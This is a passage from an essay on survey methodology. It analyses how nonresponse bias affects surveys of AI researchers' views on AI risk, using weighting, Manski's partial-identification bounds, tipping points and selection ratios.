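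Some of the three-point change may be noise. Only 60 economists contributed to the participation forecasts, and people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few heavily weighted people are on one side of it. Karger and colleagues judged the samples of 27 industry and 25 policy professionals too small to weight, and they advise readers to treat the results as describing only the people they recruited.

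### What counts as a response at University College London

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) sampled more broadly. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, offering no payment, and sent two reminders. The number of respondents depends on what counts as a response.

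| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report the 7.6% response rate, citing a standard definition from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that counts partly completed surveys as responses. But they analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, who were about 4% of those invited. Both figures are correct, but the second is the right value of r for judging how much the missing answers could change the results.

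The choice of response rate makes little difference to the likely size of the bias. If nonrespondents differ from respondents by 10 points on some question, the formula (1 − r)(p − q) gives an error of 9.2 points with the higher rate and 9.6 with the lower one. The choice matters more when people compare surveys. ESPAI's 15.0% counts everyone who answered at least one question, and the matching UCL figure is 7.6%. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates are roughly 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for UCL. Between the start of the survey and the analysis, UCL also lost 44% of its respondents, while only about 5% of ESPAI's left early. Dropping out partway is therefore a larger source of missing answers in the UCL survey than in ESPAI.

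O'Donovan and colleagues call their method a "purposive, convenience sampling approach". In purposive sampling, researchers pick people who suit the aims of the study. In convenience sampling, they take people who are easy to reach. Neither method gives every member of the population a known chance of being selected, so the usual margin of error isn't justified.

The label fits the choice of arXiv better than it fits the next step, in which O'Donovan and colleagues randomly sampled 60% of the authors on their list. If all 99,516 people sampled had answered, the results would have described the full list to within about 0.2 percentage points. The main weakness is that 96% of them are missing from the analysis. The paper describes no weighting and no comparison with nonrespondents. A comparison by country would have been a good place to start, because more of the respondents worked in the UK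 (11%) than in China (8%), which is very unlikely to reflect where people who write AI papers work.

The label is a fair warning, but O'Donovan and colleagues don't consistently follow it. They write that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but their abstract states that "only 3% of AI researchers" put existential risk first. This claim is about researchers in general, but it is based on the 3.7% of invitees who answered the question.

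### Surveys that compared traits but did not weight

A group led by Baobao Zhang surveyed authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2019. Two of the group's papers give different response rates for this survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 524 of 3,030 people responded, or 17%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 524 of 2,652, or 20%. The larger total is close to the smaller one plus the 352 people from ESPAI's 2016 wave whom the group contacted again. But 84 of those people responded, so including them should have changed the number of responses too. If the 524 include those 84, the response rate among the newly contacted authors was closer to 17%.

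Of the 524 respondents, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, partly because a technical error left some questions out of some people's surveys. The aggregate forecast of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 comes from 289 people, or 11% of the authors contacted.

To check for bias, Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on all respondents and a random sample of 446 nonrespondents, much as AI Impacts did four years later. Respondents were more junior. A third were PhD students, compared with 20% of nonrespondents, and respondents' average h-index, a measure of how much someone has published and how often it is cited, was 14.4, against 19.7 for nonrespondents. Respondents were also more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%), but the share working in industry was almost identical (35% against 36%), presumably because some people do both. So ESPAI's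 large industry gap may depend on how one classifies people with two jobs.

The differences were too large to be chance, but Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias" and left the answers unweighted. Their data suggest that they were right about these traits. Neither citations nor academic employment clearly predicted how soon a respondent expected human-level machine intelligence. In one of their models, respondents who had studied in Asia did have clearly shorter timelines, by 49%, than those who had studied in North America. But 39% of respondents and 43% of nonrespondents had studied in Asia, so weighting would raise that group's share by only about 3 points. Even if everyone else's timelines were as long as those of respondents who had studied in North America, weighting would move the 2060 forecast earlier by less than a year. Neither paper includes this calculation,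 which is more useful to readers than a general statement that the bias is not concerning.

Weighting could have changed a result of the NLP Community Metasurvey. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, about controversies in their field. Their target group was people with at least two papers in three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and they counted 6,323 of them. Anyone could take the survey, which they advertised on Twitter, in Slack channels, through the ACL's mailing list and with flyers and stickers at a conference. They also promised $10 to charity for each response. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in the target group, or about 5% of that group.

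Michael and colleagues compared these 327 respondents with the ACL's membership figures. The gender balance looked about right, but 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of members, and only 8% were in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 26%. They reported unweighted percentages despite these differences.

One question was whether a language model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Overall, 51% of respondents agreed, including 61% of those in the United States, which implies about 37% agreement among everyone else. Weighting US respondents down to 35% of the total lowers overall agreement to 0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% = 45%, which is no longer a majority. This is a rough illustration, since ACL members are not the same people as frequent ACL authors, and the few respondents from Asia would have to represent many colleagues.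 The correction is large because US respondents are both badly overrepresented and unusually likely to agree.

Michael and colleagues worried most about an imbalance in Twitter use, since 37% of respondents had heard about the survey there. They asked respondents how much they used Twitter, but nobody knows what share of the target group uses it, so there was no population figure to weight to. An analyst can look up where someone works or when they published, but has little way to tell whether they read Twitter without posting.

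### Pew weighted the public and left the experts alone

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center compiled a list of 8,377 U.S.-based authors and speakers from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them and received 1,013 responses, or 13%. Pew did not weight the responses because "there is no definitive source of population benchmarks for this group", and it says the answers represent only the people who gave them. In Pew's *Q&A* about the study, the researcher Brian Kennedy contrasts the expert survey with Pew's surveys of American adults, whose characteristics are known.

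Pew treats its survey of the public as representative because it could weight the results to known population totals, even though the cumulative response rate was 3%, less than a quarter of the experts' rate. The survey used a standing panel. Of the panel members invited, 91% responded, but the cumulative rate also accounts for everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it.

Pew reports a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for the experts, which is the margin for a simple random sample of 1,013 people. But Pew invited everyone on its list who had an email address rather than drawing a random sample, and the respondents selected themselves. The margin is hard to reconcile with the advice that the answers represent only those who responded.

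Zhang and colleagues compared machine learning researchers with the American public and, like Pew, weighted only the public sample. Their weights came from the polling company YouGov. Another large survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues in 2025, covered 2,352 AI scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Bao's team found them as corresponding authors in the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and had a response rate of 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues call the survey "more robust" than ESPAI but don't mention whether it used weights.

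The other five surveys compare as follows.

| Survey | Invited or in target group | Respondents | Share | Handling of nonresponse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | 4,866 | 147 | 3% | Weighted the economists only |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% | Neither compared nor weighted |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Compared with nonrespondents |
| Michael and colleagues | 6,323 | 327 | 5% | Compared with ACL figures |
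| Pew Research Center | 7,933 | 1,013 | 13% | Neither compared nor weighted the experts |

### Weighting to which population?

Pew's objection applies to all of these surveys. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts comparable to a government's count of its adult citizens, so researchers who want population totals must first decide who qualifies. Their choices vary widely. Zhang and colleagues' two conferences yielded 2,652 authors, ESPAI's six venues about 21,800, and UCL's four arXiv categories 165,226. Pew included business summits and ethics conferences, and added NeurIPS affinity groups such as Women in Machine Learning to reach people whom a list of technical papers might miss.

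The choice of target population can affect the result more than the nonresponse that the weights are meant to correct. In the earlier illustration with ESPAI, 30% of industry respondents and 40% of the others held some view, and weighting to the six venues moved the result from 38.2% to 37.2%. Suppose instead that the target is everyone who does technical work on AI, and that half of them are in industry. With the same answers, the result is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 35%, and an industry respondent's weight rises from 1.54 to 2.7.

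Even that assumes that company researchers who publish can stand in for those who don't. Zhang and colleagues warn that their conferences may underrepresent "product focused industry researchers", who had no chance of receiving the survey.

Karger and colleagues had no census to weight to, so they weighted to their own invitation list, which reflects many of their own choices. For example, they invited everyone on their lists of well-known economists, but only a random 1,000 of the 2,203 people in one of their pools from leading economics departments. Inviting all 2,203 would have changed the share of experienced economists in the frame, and therefore the weights. The list also included people who did not meet the criteria, among them 21 of the 90 economists who completed the survey.

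The usual reply is that a published list of venues makes the target population explicit. Anyone can count and look up the people who published at ESPAI's six venues in 2022. Weighted results would be estimates for that group, even if critics think it is the wrong one. Michael and colleagues chose their publication threshold for a similar reason, because they wanted an objective reference group for assessing response bias.

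This reply is right about nonresponse. Correcting for people who ignored an invitation requires knowing who was invited, not a census of the field. Pew's argument is a good reason not to call its results representative of all AI experts, but a poor reason not to weight at all. Pew had a list of 7,933 people, with conferences for all of them and affiliations for many, so it could have checked whether speakers at business summits responded less often than academic authors. Weighting for such differences would have given a better estimate for the people on the list, which Pew could have presented as describing only them.

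The reply fails when a headline changes "authors at six venues" to "AI researchers", because the target is no longer explicit and the weights do not support the new claim. That claim needs evidence that people outside the list think like those on it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on ESPAI's first wave, offers a little. The machine learning authors it surveyed gave 2057 as the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. A separate survey by Toby Walsh asked an almost identical question and got 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. These dates are close for forecasts 40 years out, but Walsh's respondents also chose whether to answer, and agreement about dates is weak evidence of agreement about the risk of extinction.

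## Worst-case bounds that assume nothing about nonrespondents

Every weighted estimate rests on the assumption that nonrespondents think like respondents with the same traits. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued since the late 1980s that researchers should first work out what they can conclude without any such assumption. They can then add assumptions one at a time, so that readers see how much of the result depends on each. His reason is that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026). Without assumptions, the data often narrow a quantity only to a range, and economists then call the quantity partially identified.

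### Deriving the bounds

The identity P = rp + (1 − r)q contains one unknown. The survey supplies r and p but provides no information about q, except that q is a share and must lie between 0 and 1. Setting q to 0 gives the lowest possible value of P, and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

rp ≤ P ≤ rp + (1 − r).

These worst-case bounds are as narrow as the data allow, because every value between them corresponds to some possible q. Anyone who reports a narrower range or a single number has added an assumption. The distance between the bounds is the nonresponse rate, 1 − r, whatever the respondents answered. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, notes that only better data, such as data with fewer missing answers, will narrow the range.

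For the headline share, r is 2,704/18,459, or 14.65%, and p is 38%. The lower bound is 0.1465 × 38% = 5.57%, and the upper bound is 5.57% + 85.35% = 90.92%. So between 5.6% and 90.9% of the people invited would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

The same reasoning works for a mean, as long as the answers have a lowest and highest possible value. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so the nonrespondents' mean must too. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%. The mean for everyone invited is therefore between 1.3% and 86.7%.

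Both calculations use the 18,459 working addresses as the population, but the opinions of the roughly 3,300 authors whom AI Impacts could not reach are missing too.

| Population | People | r | Headline share | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 14.6% | 5.6% to 90.9% | 1.3% to 86.7% |
| All addresses contacted | 20,066 | 13.5% | 5.1% to 91.6% | 1.2% to 87.7% |
| All names from the six venues | about 21,800 | 12.4% | 4.7% to 92.3% | 1.1% to 88.7% |

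The bottom row applies to claims about everyone who published at these venues in 2022. Using the top row for such claims assumes that authors without a working address think like the rest. That is probably close to true, and the difference between the rows is small in any case.

Surveys with lower response rates have even wider bounds. University College London's survey had a response rate of 3.7%, and 3% of respondents put existential risk first, so the bounds are 0.1% and 96.4%.

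The bounds also depend on how the question is worded, because they use respondents' answers without adjustment. With the extinction question that produced 51%, the bounds would be about 7% and 93%.

### Why the median has no bounds

The median is this survey's most quoted figure, but because fewer than half of the people invited responded, the data alone place no limits on it.

If r is below one half, the population median could be any value v between 0% and 100%. The data don't rule out that every nonrespondent would have answered v, in which case v would be the answer of more than half the population and therefore the median. In the 2023 survey, the median for everyone invited would be 0% if all 15,755 people who didn't answer the question had said 0%, and 60% if they had all said 60%.

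When more than half respond, bounds do exist. The median is lowest if all the missing answers are below it and highest if they are all above it. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, give general formulas for such cases. With no assumptions, the population median lies between two percentiles of the respondents' answers:

1 − 1/(2r) and 1/(2r).

At an 80% response rate, the bounds on the population median are the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of respondents' answers. If 80% of those invited had taken part and their answers had been distributed like the ones AI Impacts received, the median could still be anywhere from below 5% to about 10%. Because 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more, showing that at least half of the population would do so, without assumptions about nonrespondents, would have required a response rate of 87% (50% / 57.8%).

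The mean has bounds at any response rate above zero, though they may be wide, while the median has none until half of the population has answered. Missing answers are therefore a bigger problem for the median, which researchers often prefer to the mean because a few extreme answers barely affect it.

### What survives without assumptions

About 1,030 authors at these venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance (38% of 2,704). That number is a minimum, whatever nonrespondents believe. It refutes the claim that almost nobody in the field is worried, because these people would make up nearly 5% of all the authors at six leading venues even if every other author dismissed the risk. A thousand published researchers are hard to dismiss as a few eccentrics, even if one considers 5% "almost nobody". A fairer objection is that the question asked respondents to assume that high-level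 machine intelligence will exist, so some of them may think the danger is real but very distant.

About 1,680 respondents put the risk below 10%, so it also isn't true that practically everyone in the field puts it at 10% or more.

Grace and colleagues write that their results suggest concern about existential risk is "not limited to a small number of experts" but is "widely held within the AI research community". The first claim holds whatever the nonrespondents think, but whether concern is widely held depends on their views, unless a share of 5% is enough to count.

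### Weighting does not narrow the bounds

Information about nonrespondents' traits doesn't narrow the bounds without assumptions about their opinions. Suppose the analyst divides the population into industry and academia and knows the response rate in each. The share of nonrespondents who hold the view can still be anything from 0% to 100% in both sectors. Combining the lowest possibilities across sectors gives rp again, and combining the highest gives rp + (1 − r). Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, call weighting "useless" in this situation.

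The bounds can still show what a weighted estimate assumes about nonrespondents. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, estimated the share of a cohort of young Americans who had jobs in 1991. The response rate was 81.6%, and 78.0% of respondents were employed, so the bounds were about 64% and 82%. The weights supplied with the data gave an estimate of 79.6%. Solving the identity for q shows that this estimate can be right only if 86.7% of nonrespondents had jobs, compared with 78.0% of respondents. Horowitz and Manski point out that another study of the same survey had found lower employment among people who dropped out.

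The same check works for AI surveys. In the earlier illustration with invented opinions, weighting by sector moved an estimate from 38.2% to 37.2%. At a 15% response rate, accepting the weighted figure means assuming that q is 37.0%. Someone who doubts that nonrespondents are so similar to respondents has no reason to accept it.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

The first assumption worth adding is about direction. Many people who distrust the survey suspect that worried researchers were keener to take it. If they are right, nonrespondents are on average no more concerned than respondents, so q is at most p. The upper bound then falls to

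rp + (1 − r)p = p.

Under this assumption, the headline share is at most 38%, and its range shrinks from 85 points to 32. Economists call the assumption monotone because it fixes the direction of a difference but not its size. It applies only to the average, so many individual nonrespondents could still be very worried. The mean then lies between 1.3% and 9%. Bounding the median requires the slightly stronger assumption that nonrespondents are no more likely than respondents to give an answer above any given probability. The median then lies between 0% and 5%.

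Someone who believes the opposite, as Katja Grace did when she argued that an unbiased survey would find AI more risky, gets a range of 38% to 90.9%. Critics who use nonresponse to dismiss the headline share usually have the first direction in mind, so that direction is more useful to pursue. The next step is to set a lower bound on q.

| Assumption about nonrespondents | Range for the headline share |
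|---|---|
| None | 5.6% to 90.9% |
| No more concerned than respondents (q at most 38%) | 5.6% to 38% |
| The same, and at least 10% hold the view | 14.1% to 38% |
| The same, and at least half as many as among respondents (19%) | 21.8% to 38% |
| The same, and within 10 points of respondents (28%) | 29.5% to 38% |
| Identical to respondents | 38% |

The assumptions get harder to defend with each row. People who quote the 38% as the view of the field are making the assumption in the last row, the only one that gives a single number.

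Another kind of assumption compares groups. In an example from Manski, data on three doctors' patients put the chance of survival between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If the patients of all three have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges at once, and therefore between 50% and 60%. This works badly for ESPAI because response was low in every known group. Taking the earlier illustrative figures, suppose 9.7% of industry researchers responded and 30% of them held the view, while 17.1% of everyone else responded and 40% of them did. If the two populations really held the same opinions, the overlap of their bounds would run from 6.8% to 89.7%. That is hardly an improvement, and company and university researchers may well disagree. (Randomly varied payments would provide groups that really should hold the same opinions.)

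### Tipping points

One can find how low q would have to be before a particular claim became false, instead of choosing a value for q. Kline and Santos recommend this approach for missing data in general and compare it to reporting p-values, which let readers apply their own standard of proof.

Suppose the claim is that P is at least c. Rearranging the identity shows that the claim fails when

q < (c − rp) / (1 − r).

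For the claim that at least a fifth of invited authors gave an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance or more, the tipping point is (0.20 − 0.0557)/0.8535, or 16.9%.

| Claim about everyone invited | Share of respondents | Fails if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% gave a 10% chance or more | 38% | never fails |
| At least 10% did | 38% | 5.2% |
| At least 20% did | 38% | 16.9% |
| At least 25% did | 38% | 22.8% |
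| At least a third did | 38% | 32.5% |
| At least half gave a 5% chance or more | 57.8% | 48.7% |

In the last row, p and q refer to the share giving at least 5%, so the calculation is (0.5 − 0.1465 × 0.578)/0.8535.

Some of the claims are much more sensitive to nonresponse than others. The headline share stays above 10% unless nonrespondents are less than a seventh as likely as respondents to hold the view, and above 20% unless they are less than half as likely. By contrast, the claim that most authors gave at least a 5% chance is false if nonrespondents are a little over 9 points less likely than respondents to have that view, and the population median would then be below the 5% that newspapers and papers quote. A gap of that size seems plausible when 85% of the people surveyed didn't respond.

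How well each claim holds up depends on the distance between the survey result and the value at which the claim fails. That distance is less than 8 points for the majority claim and 18 for the claim that at least a fifth gave 10% or more. This is awkward because the majority claim sounds more modest than the headline share. Its threshold is a 5% chance rather than 10%, and 57.8% looks comfortably above half.

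The choice of population makes little difference. With all 21,800 names as the denominator, the tipping point for a fifth rises from 16.9% to 17.5%, and the tipping point for the majority claim rises from 48.7% to 48.9%. Some readers may find these tipping points easier to judge as ratios between the response rates of people who hold the view and people who don't than as values of q.

### Confidence intervals for bounds

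The bounds themselves can be uncertain if the people invited are a random sample from a larger population, because another sample would have given slightly different values of r and p. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish two kinds of 95% interval. One contains the entire range between the true bounds in 95% of samples, and the other contains the true value of P in at least 95% of samples.

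The second kind is narrower. If the bounds are far apart, the true P can be close to only one of them, so an error at just one end could put P outside the interval. The analyst can therefore extend each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. With a known response rate and n respondents, the interval runs from

r(p − 1.645s) to r(p + 1.645s) + (1 − r), where s = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the headline share, s is 0.93 points. Multiplying it by 1.645 and r gives 0.2 points, so the interval runs from 5.3% to 91.1%. An interval for the whole range would run from 5.3% to 91.2%.

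The choice between them matters more when few answers are missing. As the response rate approaches 100%, the formula above gives an interval shorter than the ordinary one for a survey with no missing answers, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski correct this with a multiplier that rises from 1.645 to 1.96 as the gap between the bounds closes. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) found that their general version of the correction relied on an unstated assumption about how precisely researchers can estimate that gap, and proposed alternatives. None of this affects ESPAI, where the gap is 85 points.

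The bounds on the headline share need no confidence interval if the claim is about the people AI Impacts invited. AI Impacts wrote to everyone with an address, so 1,030 is a count of people, not an estimate from a sample. Confidence intervals matter for surveys such as University College London's, which invited a random 60% of the authors on its list, but even there sampling error is tiny compared with the uncertainty from missing answers. Horowitz and Manski drew the same conclusion from their employment example, where more than 80% had responded, and called sampling variation "a second-order concern".

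### The total margin of error

A poll's margin of error usually covers only random sampling. Dominitz and Manski propose replacing it with a "total margin of error" that also covers nonresponse. They calculate it by taking the square root of the largest possible mean square error (the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias).

To make that value as small as possible when nothing is known about nonrespondents, they recommend reporting the midpoint of the estimated bounds. The estimate and its total margin of error are then

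rp + ½(1 − r) and ½√(r²/n + (1 − r)²).

Dominitz and Manski's main example is a *New York Times*/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters from the summer of 2024. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, so the response rate was about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Under Dominitz and Manski's method, the result becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

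For the headline share, the method gives 48.2%, plus or minus 42.7 points. Random variation in who answered adds almost nothing to that margin, which would be about 0.1 points without the nonresponse term.

The margin is a fair summary of how little the data establish, but the midpoint is a poor estimate for this kind of survey, because using it amounts to assuming that exactly half of nonrespondents hold the view. That assumption may be a natural starting point in a close race between two candidates, the case Dominitz and Manski analyse, but not for a question about extinction, where the share depends on an arbitrary threshold. If AI Impacts had counted only people who gave at least a 90% chance, the midpoint would still be above 42%.

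The problem is even clearer with means. The midpoint for extremely bad outcomes is 44%, while respondents gave 9% on average. Midpoints calculated the same way for all five kinds of outcome add up to 228%, when they should total 100%. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a paper on measuring local public opinion, warns that a range of this kind "has no natural centre". ESPAI's users would do better to report the two ends of the range without a midpoint.

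The total margin of error becomes more useful with an assumption about nonrespondents. Dominitz and Manski consider the possibility that supporters of the trailing candidate are less likely to answer. If support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the poll result becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, and the apparent lead disappears.

If we assume that ESPAI's nonrespondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points in either direction, Dominitz and Manski's method keeps the respondents' 38% as the estimate and gives a total margin of error of 8.6 points. The conventional margin is 1.8 points. This comparison understates the difference, because the conventional margin multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and the total margin of error doesn't. Reporting the result as "38%, plus or minus 8.6 points, if nonrespondents are within 10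 points of respondents" gives readers the condition along with the number.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Statisticians have long raised this objection. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey used bounds of this kind to examine nonresponse in the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour. According to Manski, Cochran judged in 1977 that the resulting error figures were too large to be useful, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that he abandoned such bounds because they were often very conservative. When Manski presented early results in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

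Kline and Santos object that worst-case bounds allow for patterns of nonresponse that most researchers would consider implausible. Both ends of the range for ESPAI require such patterns. For the headline share to be 5.6%, every invited author who held the view must have answered the question, while fewer than 10% of the others did. For it to be 90.9%, everyone who did not hold the view must have answered, compared with 6% of those who did. But some people on each side surely were on holiday, never saw the email, or don't answer surveys.

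Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, replies that wide bounds reflect real uncertainty, which assumptions that lack credibility cannot remove. An analyst can give a client a point estimate only by inventing what the data leave out. Manski also argues that the bounds provide some common ground, because people with different beliefs about nonrespondents can all accept them. *Bounding MrP* adds a practical use for the bounds, which is that wider bounds show that any single estimate depends more on assumptions. For ESPAI, a statement about everyone invited relies on assumed answers for 85% of them.

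Manski is right to distrust the usual assumption that nonresponse is random. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), a paper on measuring poverty, calls this assumption implausible for voluntary surveys, even though the agencies that run them routinely use weights based on it. Kline and Santos checked a similar assumption directly, using tax records for people in a 1973 US survey. Among people with the same demographic traits, those with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to have no valid earnings data in the survey. This is a documented case of nonignorable nonresponse, though it concerns earnings rather than opinions about AI.

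The reply is less convincing as a defence of stopping at the bounds. Agreeing that the share lies between 5.6% and 90.9% settles almost no interesting disagreement. Critics who think 10% of the field is worried and supporters who think 40% is can both accept that range without learning who is right. The bounds also make no use of the well-known fact that people ignore surveys for many reasons unrelated to their opinions. Manski partly accepts this, writing that intervals without assumptions may be excessively conservative when analysts have some understanding of nonresponse. He sees "much middle ground" between assuming nothing and assuming that nonresponse is random.

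The width of the bounds justifies adding an assumption, but not going back to the 38%. The cases at the two ends are implausible because they require everyone in one group to answer while almost everyone in the other stays silent. An analyst can rule them out by limiting how much more readily one group answers than the other, which is a much weaker assumption than that the two groups answer at the same rate.

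## Assuming selection of limited strength

Concern about AI probably affects who answers a survey about it, but not enormously. Analysts can express this assumption as a range for how much more likely worried researchers are to respond than others, and report the results across that range.

### The selection ratio

The selection ratio, k, is the response rate of people who hold a view divided by the response rate of people who don't. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom hold some view. If 20% of those 300 answer and 10% of the other 700 do, k is 2. The respondents are then 60 people who hold the view and 70 who don't, so the survey's result is 46% when the true figure is 30%.

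In general, let a be the response rate of people who hold the view and b the response rate of everyone else. Respondents who hold it make up aP of everyone invited, and the other respondents make up b(1 − P). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of the view among respondents:

p / (1 − p) = (a / b) × P / (1 − P) = k × P / (1 − P).

So the odds in the population equal the odds in the sample divided by k. Solving for P gives

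P = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

In the example, the sample odds are 60 to 70. Dividing by 2 gives 30 to 70, or 30%.

| k | At least 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | At least 10% chance of extinction from loss of control | At least 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 67.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.67 | 47.9% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 (as published) | 38.0% | 51.0% | 57.8% |
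| 1.5 | 29.0% | 41.0% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 25.8% | 31.3% |

The first two rows cover the possibility that worried researchers were less likely to answer, in which case the published figures understate concern.

Each column needs its own k, because each splits researchers at a different threshold. Suppose researchers who gave at least a 10% chance were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else. The headline share would be 29.0%, as in the table. But the share giving at least 5% would be 51.7% instead of 47.7%, because those between the two thresholds were no more likely to respond than those below 5%.

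The rule doesn't include the overall response rate, because doubling both groups' response rates would double the number of respondents without changing the percentages. The response rate matters because it limits how large or small k can be. For the headline share, k can be at most 10.4, which would mean that every worried researcher answered, and at least 0.06, which would mean that everyone else answered. These limits correspond to the worst-case bounds.

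### Tipping points in terms of k

For any claim that P is at least c, the tipping point for k is the odds in the sample divided by the odds at c. The claim that a majority gave at least a 5% chance fails when k is above (0.578/0.422) / (0.5/0.5), or 1.37.

| Claim about everyone invited | Fails if k is above | Response rates at that point (holders of the view, others) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% gave a 10% chance or more | never fails | |
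| At least 10% did | 5.5 | 56%, 10% |
| At least 20% did | 2.45 | 28%, 11% |
| At least 25% did | 1.84 | 22%, 12% |
| At least a third did | 1.23 | 17%, 14% |
| At least half gave a 5% chance or more | 1.37 | 17%, 12% |

The tipping points are easier to judge as response rates. The headline share would fall to 10% only if more than half of the worried researchers had answered an email that 90% of their colleagues ignored. The median would fall below 5% if 17% of the more worried group had answered and 12% of the other, a gap that a mild difference in interest could produce. The most dramatic result, that 51% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, is also the most fragile, since that group stops being a majority at a k of 1.04.

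### lilly and Christiano on the size of the bias

In January 2024, two commenters on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued about how large the bias could be. One of them, lilly, thought bias was likely because many AI researchers seem unconcerned about AI's risks, might not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have given different answers. lilly added that response rates below about 70% generally raise this worry, and that the medical journals JAMA and BMJ ask for more than 60% and more than 65% respectively. lilly was therefore not inclined to change their mind much about what AI researchers in general believe, and suggested offering more money to a smaller sample.

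The journals' response-rate thresholds make sense in terms of k. If 60% of people respond and 38% of respondents hold a view, k cannot be more than about 2.1, because at least 48% of the people who don't hold the view must have answered. A 15% response rate limits k much less tightly.

A low response rate doesn't create bias by itself, so lilly's case depends more on the premise that many researchers are unconcerned. When Katja Grace asked for the basis of this premise, lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom said the survey's results did not match the views of friends and colleagues. Paul Christiano's impressions of academic opinion, however, were broadly consistent with the survey. Both impressions are weak evidence, since people mostly hear the opinions of colleagues they choose to talk to.

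Christiano asked lilly how strong the selection effect might be, then tried a number himself. If researchers concerned about risk were three times as likely to answer, he wrote, the 40% or so who gave at least a 10% chance would really be only 20%. He found a threefold effect "implausibly large" and said that even a twofold one would surprise him. The invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious reason for people's views on risk to have a huge effect on whether they took part, and the effect would be smaller still if they answered mainly for the money. Response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5 to 1, and he expected a roughly similar difference between people with different opinions. So the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%".

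His arithmetic for the threefold case is slightly off. With k at 3, 40% becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or 18%. A k of 2.7 is enough to give 20%. His final range is right, as a k of 1.5 gives 31% and its inverse gives 50%. The range is 29% to 48% if we start from the published 38% instead of a rounded 40%.

The headline share stays above a quarter throughout that range, but the majority claim fails within it, at 1.37. Christiano's estimate is therefore less reassuring about the survey's most quoted median than about the figure he was discussing.

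### Do demographic gaps say anything about opinion gaps?

Christiano's range depends on inferring opinion gaps from demographic gaps, and he acknowledged having little evidence for that inference. One minor difficulty is that the largest demographic gap is probably closer to the 1.8 calculated earlier for industry, which would widen the range for the headline share to between 25% and 52%.

A bigger problem is that a gap in response rates between groups produces a much smaller gap between people with different opinions, unless the groups disagree almost completely. In the earlier illustration, weighting by sector moved the result only from 38.2% to 37.2%, the same change that a k of 1.04 would produce. If opinion affected participation only through traits like employer, k would be very close to 1, and Christiano's range would be far too wide.

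But opinion can also affect participation directly, and demographic gaps do not bound the size of that effect. Someone deciding whether to spend 16 minutes on a survey about the future of AI is likely to consider whether the subject seems worthwhile, and that may depend more on their views about AI than on their employer.

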